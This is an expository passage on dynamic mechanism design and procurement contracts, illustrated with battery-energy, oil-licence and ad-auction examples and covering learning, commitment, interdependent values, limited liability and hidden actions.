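All the efficient mechanisms and profit-maximising contracts use the transition law to value the future. In the battery example, suppose an idle battery loses its charge before round 2 with probability 0.2. Both sellers know this, but the buyer's model leaves it out.

Losing the charge costs 10 if A needs its unit and 5 on average if it doesn't. Holding the unit therefore raises the expected total cost by 0.2 × (5 + 5q), to 8 + 6q. Selling in round 1 still costs 5 + 10q.

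| | Buyer's model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| A should sell in round 1 if q is below | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Value to A and the buyer of holding A's charge for round 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Pivot payment to B for supplying in round 1 | 10 | 8 |

At q = 0.6, the buyer would leave the unit in the battery, at an expected total cost of 11.6 instead of 11. A expects to make 1 by selling and 0.4 by holding, so it will falsely claim that q is below 0.4, which happens to correct the buyer's mistake.

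B's lies do harm. The buyer overpays B by 2 for supplying in round 1, so B wants to win that round whenever q is above 0.25. If B knows that q is 0.3, it can win by reporting a cost of 6 instead of 7. This raises B's expected profit from 5 to 5.2 and the expected total cost from 8 to 9.8.

### Learning how types change

A buyer could estimate the transition law while the auctions are running. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, design an algorithm for an auctioneer who at first knows neither the law nor what each allocation is worth. The algorithm runs in episodes of increasing length. Each episode starts with some rounds without payments, in which the market settles into its long-run pattern under the current allocation rule. Bidders then start paying. They report what they gained in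 every round, and at the end of the episode the auctioneer updates its estimates and recalculates the payments.

VCG payments depend on what the others would have achieved without a given bidder, so the auctioneer has to evaluate allocation rules it never uses. To gather the data, it tries each allocation with at least some minimum probability in every state. For example, a buyer of stored energy would sometimes have to deliberately discharge a battery that isn't the best choice.

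With high probability, average surplus eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible. A bidder also can't raise its long-run average payoff by lying, as long as its rivals' reports depend only on the current state and allocation, not on what happened earlier. Neither result guarantees much about the first few months.

The model fits batteries poorly. It assumes that the auctioneer directly observes the state, including each battery's charge, and that bidders hide only what each allocation is worth to them. It also assumes that any state can follow any other within one round, but a battery that takes four hours to fill can't go from empty to full in a five-minute round. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) considers an auctioneer who repeats the whole procedure many times, which might suit batteries that start each day full.

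When the planner learns from reports, participants can also have a new reason to lie. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations* (Liu, 2018) describes Alex Gershkov and Benny Moldovanu's result that if nobody knows the distribution of types, one participant's report changes what the planner expects of later participants.

Suppose a buyer needs one unit, either from A today or from another seller tomorrow. The other seller's cost will average 3 if A's cost is 4, and 7 if A's cost is 6, so the buyer should buy from A only if A's cost is high. No payment made today can achieve this. If A's cost is 6, A will sell only if it receives at least 6 more for selling than for not selling. But then A would also claim a cost of 6 when its cost was 4.

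The buyer can solve the problem by waiting until tomorrow to pay A, and then paying it the other seller's reported cost. With this payment, A expects to gain 1 by selling if its cost is 6 and to lose 1 by selling if its cost is 4. Gershkov and Moldovanu likewise found that efficient mechanisms exist in their model if all payments can be delayed until the last period.

### Mechanisms that need no forecast

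*Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2020) does without forecasts of later rounds. Its standard example is online advertising, where an auctioneer sells one item per period. The auctioneer knows the distribution of bidders' values for the current item but not for later ones, because internet traffic can change suddenly. A *non-clairvoyant* mechanism sets today's allocation and payments without using later distributions. Truthful reporting must be best for a bidder whatever the later distributions turn out to be, provided the bidder is also truthful in later rounds.

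Their mechanisms keep a notional bank balance for each bidder. In a two-period example with one bidder, the bidder gets the first item for free, and the value it reports for that item becomes its balance. In period 2, the auctioneer charges an advance equal to the smaller of the balance and the second item's average value. It then offers the second item at a price that makes the bidder's expected gain equal to the advance.

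Suppose the bidder reported 0.32 in period 1, and the second item's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The bidder pays an advance of 0.32 and can then buy the item for 0.2. Its expected gain from that price is (1 − 0.2)²/2 = 0.32, so it breaks even on average in period 2. The same is true of any other balance, so the bidder has no reason to misreport in period 1. An honest bidder also can't end up worse off overall, because the advance never exceeds what it gained from the free item.

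| Setting | Guaranteed share of the best revenue with full knowledge of later distributions |
|---|---|
| One bidder, any number of periods | 1/3 |
| Several bidders, any number of periods | 1/5 |
| Two periods | 1/2, the highest possible |
| Many periods, with bounded values and averages not close to zero | Approaches 1 |

The limit is 1/2 because the auctioneer must treat the first item the same way whether or not a valuable one will follow. If it gives the first item away to build a balance and nothing follows, it earns nothing. If it charges the best single-period price, it misses the chance to earn much more from the second item. Guaranteeing these shares is still useful, because even the best separate auctions can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what a linked mechanism earns.

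This model requires a bidder's values to be independent over time and unaffected by earlier allocations, which excludes batteries. An efficient buyer of stored energy also can't ignore the future, whatever payments it uses. Suppose A is certain not to need its unit. Using that unit at once leads to a total cost of 1 if B's cost in round 2 will be 1, and 9 if B's cost will be 9. Holding it leads to a total cost of 7 in both cases. Without a forecast of B's cost, the buyer can't tell which choice is right.

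### Buyers who cannot commit

A buyer who wants efficiency needs to commit only to the current round's payments, but one who wants to maximise its own gain must commit for the whole relationship. Without that longer commitment, a seller may refuse a profitable deal now to avoid revealing a low cost and getting worse terms later (the *ratchet effect*).

Suppose a unit is worth 1 to the buyer in each of two rounds. The seller's cost is the same in both rounds and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer commits to its offers in advance, it offers 0.5 twice. Without commitment, the buyer would respond to a refusal in round 1 by offering 0.75 in round 2, because it would know that the cost was above 0.5. A seller with a cost of 0.4 would therefore refuse the first offer, since it would make 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 by accepting twice and 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 by waiting.

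Balu Sivan's lecture slides *Dynamic Mechanism Design* work out the equilibrium for a seller facing a customer. The corresponding equilibrium for a buyer facing a seller is below.

| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in round 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Costs at which the seller accepts | Below 0.5 | Below 0.4 |
| Offer in round 2 after acceptance | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Offer in round 2 after refusal | 0.5 | 0.7 |
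| Buyer's expected gain | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the second column, accepting 0.7 reveals a low cost and lowers the next offer to 0.4. A seller with a cost of exactly 0.4 earns 0.3 whether it accepts immediately or waits.

The loss here is only a tenth, but it can be much larger in a long relationship. Sivan reviews results by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole from 1988 and by Klaus Schmidt from 1993, for customers with a finite number of possible values. In procurement terms, the buyer pays a price equal to the highest possible cost in all but the last few rounds, because a low-cost seller that revealed its cost would lose profit in too many future rounds.

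Some limited forms of commitment help. Devanur, Peres and Sivan studied a seller who promises never to raise its price but may still lower it. When values are uniformly distributed, this seller's revenue grows with the number of rounds, which often doesn't happen without the promise. Competition can help too. Immorlica and colleagues found that a seller who posts one price for several customers can secure a constant fraction of the revenue it would get with commitment by raising the price slowly while at least two customers are still interested. A buyer could similarly lower its offer while at least two sellers were willing to supply.

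All these examples assume that costs never change. If A's need for its charge today were unrelated to its need tomorrow, the buyer could not use today's report against A tomorrow. The danger comes from reports that reveal lasting facts, such as how much electricity a household usually uses in the evening.

### A revelation principle for short-term promises

The ratchet effect also undermines the usual revelation principle, because sellers may be unwilling to reveal their types to a buyer who can use that information later. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) offers a replacement for a designer who can commit to the current round's rules but not to later ones.

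In Doval and Skreta's version, the agent reports its type to a device. The designer sees the device's output, a belief about the agent's type, but not the report. The allocation can depend on the report only through this output. They prove that such mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of more general ones, with the agent always taking part and reporting truthfully. The output must also be accurate, so a designer who sees a probability of 0.3 can rely on it.

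Suppose a seller's cost is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, and never changes. A unit is worth 8 to the buyer. If the device always revealed the cost, a low-cost seller would be offered only 1 tomorrow, but could get 5 by claiming a high cost. The buyer would therefore have to make an honest report worth an extra 4 to that seller today.

Now suppose the device reveals a low cost with probability 0.6, and otherwise produces the same output as for a high cost. After that output, the buyer puts the probability of a low cost at 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. It then prefers to offer 5, for a certain gain of 3, rather than 1, for an average gain of 7 × 2/7 = 2. An honest low-cost seller therefore has a 0.4 chance of being offered 5 tomorrow, so honesty needs to earn the seller only 2.4 more than lying would today.

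The designer thus chooses both what to buy and how much to learn. The mechanism must satisfy the usual truthfulness and participation constraints, and the designer must also want to carry out its later plans when the time comes. Doval and Skreta extend the result to Markov types whose transitions depend on the allocation, so it can apply to a battery that drains. However, it covers only one agent, so it does not apply to a buyer facing several competing batteries.

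### Batteries in the same weather

When two batteries are in the same heatwave, the assumption of independent types fails, but the assumption of private values still holds because each owner's cost depends on its own need. The team mechanism then remains truthful, but the pivot and balanced team mechanisms may not.

Values are no longer private if one owner knows something that directly affects another's costs. Suppose A has a better forecast of tonight's heat than its neighbour, C. A's forecast changes what C should expect to lose by selling now, so A could change its own payment by exaggerating the heat, even under the team mechanism. Liu cites results showing that efficient, truthful mechanisms are generally impossible in a single round when values are interdependent and participants' information is independent and has several dimensions.

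Repetition can help, because later reports may provide a check on earlier ones. In Liu's example, two oil firms compete for a licence in one area and then for one in a neighbouring area. Each area contains either 4 or 6 units of oil. A licence is worth 7 to firm 1 and 6 to firm 2 if there are 4 units, and 11 to firm 1 and 12 to firm 2 if there are 6. Firm 1 should therefore win if there are 4 units and firm 2 if there are 6, but only firm 1 has tested the first area.

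No payment in the first auction can achieve this. Firm 1 would hide a rich area unless reporting 6 paid at least 11 more than reporting 4. But if reporting 6 paid over 7 more, firm 1 would also claim that a poor area was rich.

Firm 2 has tested the second area, which has a 3/4 probability of containing the same amount of oil as the first. The auctioneer can therefore delay compensating firm 1 for giving up the first licence. The auctioneer pays firm 1 either 4.5, if firm 2 later reports 4 units in the second area, or 14.5, if firm 2 reports 6.

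| Oil in area 1 | Firm 1's profit if it takes the licence | Expected compensation if it gives the licence up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 7 | ¾ × 4.5 + ¼ × 14.5 = 7 |
| 6 units | 11 | ¼ × 4.5 + ¾ × 14.5 = 12 |

Firm 1 now has no reason to lie, and its payments don't affect firm 2's incentives.

Liu generalises this to many participants and rounds. Each of a participant's possible types implies a forecast of the others' next types, and the main condition is that no such forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts implied by the participant's other types. Payments that depend on the previous round's report can then make the efficient plan within-period ex post incentive compatible. If there is a last round, it needs separate conditions, because no later report can be used to check the reports made in it.

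Correlation within a round is less dependable. Liu considers a firm that privately knows whether its information tends to agree with its rival's. The firm can first lie about this relationship, so that the auctioneer uses the wrong payments, and then profit by lying again.

### Betting on the weather

*Full surplus extraction and within‐period ex post implementation in dynamic environments* (Noda, 2019) starts with a single agent and a public signal that arrives after the allocation. A planner can use the signal if its probabilities depend on the agent's type, and in some cases can also take the agent's entire profit.

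For a battery, the signal could be tonight's temperature. Suppose A's q is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the chance of a hot night is 0.3 if q is 0.2 and 0.7 if q is 0.6. If A's only cost of selling is the risk of needing its unit, it should receive 2 when q is 0.2 and 6 when q is 0.6. An owner with a q of 0.2 would gain 4 by claiming 0.6.

The buyer can attach a bet to the report. An owner who claims 0.6 receives an extra 3 if the night is hot and pays 7 if it is not. If the claim is true, the bet is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. If the owner's q is really 0.2, the bet is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 7 = −4, which cancels the gain from lying. The buyer can then pay each owner only its expected cost, so owners keep no information rent.

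This seems too good to be true, and Liu is similarly cautious about his own results. With enough correlation and no last round, payments of this kind could implement any allocation rule, not just the efficient one. They work only if everyone knows the transition law, cares only about average payoffs, and can pay any amount, and if nobody colludes or defaults.

The payments also grow as the correlation weakens. In the oil example, suppose the two areas match with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75. To give firm 1 the same expected compensation, the auctioneer would have to pay it 34.5 if firm 2 reported 6 units and charge it 15.5 if firm 2 reported 4. A firm that had just given up a licence might be unable or unwilling to pay that charge.

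Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, shows that other agents' reports can be used to deter lies when there are finitely many types and each implies different predictions. With a continuous range of types, a fixed quadratic penalty based on those reports may not deter very small lies, because the expected penalty for a lie of size x is proportional to x², while the gain may be proportional to x.

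Participants may also learn the signal that the designer uses. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives an example in which a seller privately knows whether demand is low or high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when demand is high. Buyers value the good at either 0.5 or 1, and both types break even on average because those with the higher value are more likely to face high demand. But after one purchase, a buyer knows which price it will face from then on, and it never buys again if that price is 1.5.

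Doval and Smolin prove that when values are private and a designer keeps using the same mechanism with such participants, the designer can no longer take their whole surplus this way and does best to reveal what it knows. Their result concerns a lasting fact that only the designer knows. Tonight's weather is different, because a battery owner can't learn it from last night's payment.

### Paying after costs become known

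*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) deals with interdependent values when types change independently, so one participant's next type can't be used to check another's report. It builds on Claudio Mezzetti's 2004 single-round mechanism. In every round, participants report their types and the planner chooses an allocation. Participants then find out what the allocation is worth to them and report this too, and the planner sets the payments only after this second report.

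If A exaggerates the heat, the planner may still choose the wrong allocation, but A can no longer distort the figure the planner uses for C's cost, because C reports that cost itself. In Mezzetti's version, participants do equally well whether or not they report their realised values honestly. Nath and colleagues change the payments so that honesty is strictly better. Their mechanism is also efficient, and participants are willing to take part.

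The proof covers a restricted setting in which the planner chooses a team, and each member's payoff depends only on the types of the team's members. Participants outside the team get nothing. First-stage reports must stay secret until the second stage. The timing also fits batteries poorly, because an owner may learn only in the evening what it cost to sell the battery's charge at noon.

### Sellers who cannot pay or who walk away

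Many of the contracts described earlier require a seller to pay now in return for likely profits later. In one example, the buyer charged 0.5 for a promise to pay 1 for the next round's unit. If the seller's cost turns out to be 0.8, it makes 0.2 on the sale and loses 0.3 overall. If sellers can't bear such losses, the buyer's best option is to offer 0.5 once the seller knows its cost. By the figures in Sivan's slides, this halves the buyer's expected gain from 0.5 to 0.25.

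*Limited liability* means that a participant's losses are limited. Even pivot payments can push losses past the limit, as when A sells for 7 and then needs its unit. The growing penalties in Satchidanandan and Dahleh's mechanism for electric cars are a more serious problem, because an owner who owes more than the car could ever earn will disconnect.

Mirrokni and colleagues offer one solution for auctions with independent values, which uses bank balances. An honest bidder may pay more than an item is worth to it in one round, but its total payments never exceed the total value of the items it has won.

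*Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) imposes stricter limits. Bidders never pay more in a round than the value they get from it, and they can leave at any time. Without these limits, the auctioneer could auction the whole stream of items at the start and collect the second-highest total value, even though it has no probability distribution for bidders' values.

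For two bidders, Braverman and colleagues find a mechanism that guarantees 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent, of that revenue, apart from a fixed amount that matters little over many rounds. They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than 2/e, or about 74 per cent.

The basic method lets a bidder earn a larger share of each item by paying. If the auctioneer knows that the items are worth 100 to a bidder in total, the bidder starts with 37 per cent of each item and gets the whole item once it has paid 37. The bidder therefore wants to pay early, and it would lose its future share if it left. With two bidders, the auctioneer splits each item in half and sets each bidder's terms using the other bidder's reported total. A small refund at the end gives bidders a reason to keep paying in the last round.

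Honesty is a dominant strategy in this mechanism, even for a bidder who knows all its future values. But those values must be fixed before the first round, so the mechanism doesn't apply to a battery whose later costs depend on what it has sold.

### Secret recharging

The results so far assume that a seller's next type depends only on its current type, the allocation and chance. A seller that owns a battery, for example, may also secretly influence its next type by recharging the battery overnight, running it down, or failing to maintain it.

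Suppose A can secretly recharge after selling in round 1, at a cost of 3. A full battery in round 2 is worth 10 if A needs the unit and saves B's average cost of 5 if A doesn't. Recharging is therefore worth 5 + 5q on average, which is always more than it costs. Selling and recharging has an expected total cost of 3 + 5q, compared with 7 + 5q for holding. At q = 0.6, a buyer who didn't know that A could recharge would hold the unit at an expected cost of 10, when selling and recharging would cost 6.

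If the buyer knows about the option, it doesn't need to watch A. Under the pivot payments, A receives B's cost when A supplies in round 2 and otherwise keeps the unit for its own use, so A also gains 5 + 5q by recharging.

Athey and Segal's team mechanism covers private actions more generally. As *Efficient Teamwork* describes it, participants report all their private information, and the mechanism makes the efficient public decision and recommends a private action to each participant. Everyone's payoff is still the total surplus, so nobody gains by ignoring an efficient recommendation. Athey and Segal show that the budget can still balance if values are private and types are independent.

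The problem is harder when sellers take hidden actions and the buyer maximises its own gain. The buyer must then prevent sellers from lying, disobeying, or doing both, and checking for lying and disobedience separately is not enough.

Suppose a battery owner must deliver one unit tomorrow for a payment of 3. The owner also gets 2 today to cover the cost of recharging if they report an empty battery, but nothing today if they report a full one.

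| Owner's true state and behaviour | Profit |
|---|---|
| Full, reports full | 3 |
| Full, reports empty and buys the energy anyway | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 |
| Full, reports empty and does not recharge | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Empty, reports empty and recharges | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 |
| Empty, reports empty and does not recharge | 2 |

The contract fails because an owner with a full battery can gain by lying and then skipping the recommended recharge. Such an owner gains nothing by lying if they then follow the recommendation, and an honest owner gains nothing by ignoring it.

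Tian includes this joint check in a general theory that also allows for correlated information and for actions that affect what participants learn. The buyer's loss from hidden information and hidden actions together can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. For instance, a buyer who buys less to reduce information rents may have less hidden effort to pay for. The buyer therefore can't find its best contract by calculating the information rents first and then subtracting the cost of motivating hidden actions.

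Tian also finds that a disclosure policy that is best for each period on its own may not be best overall, because what participants learn affects their later actions. For example, if a buyer announces that tomorrow's demand will be low, owners may not recharge tonight.
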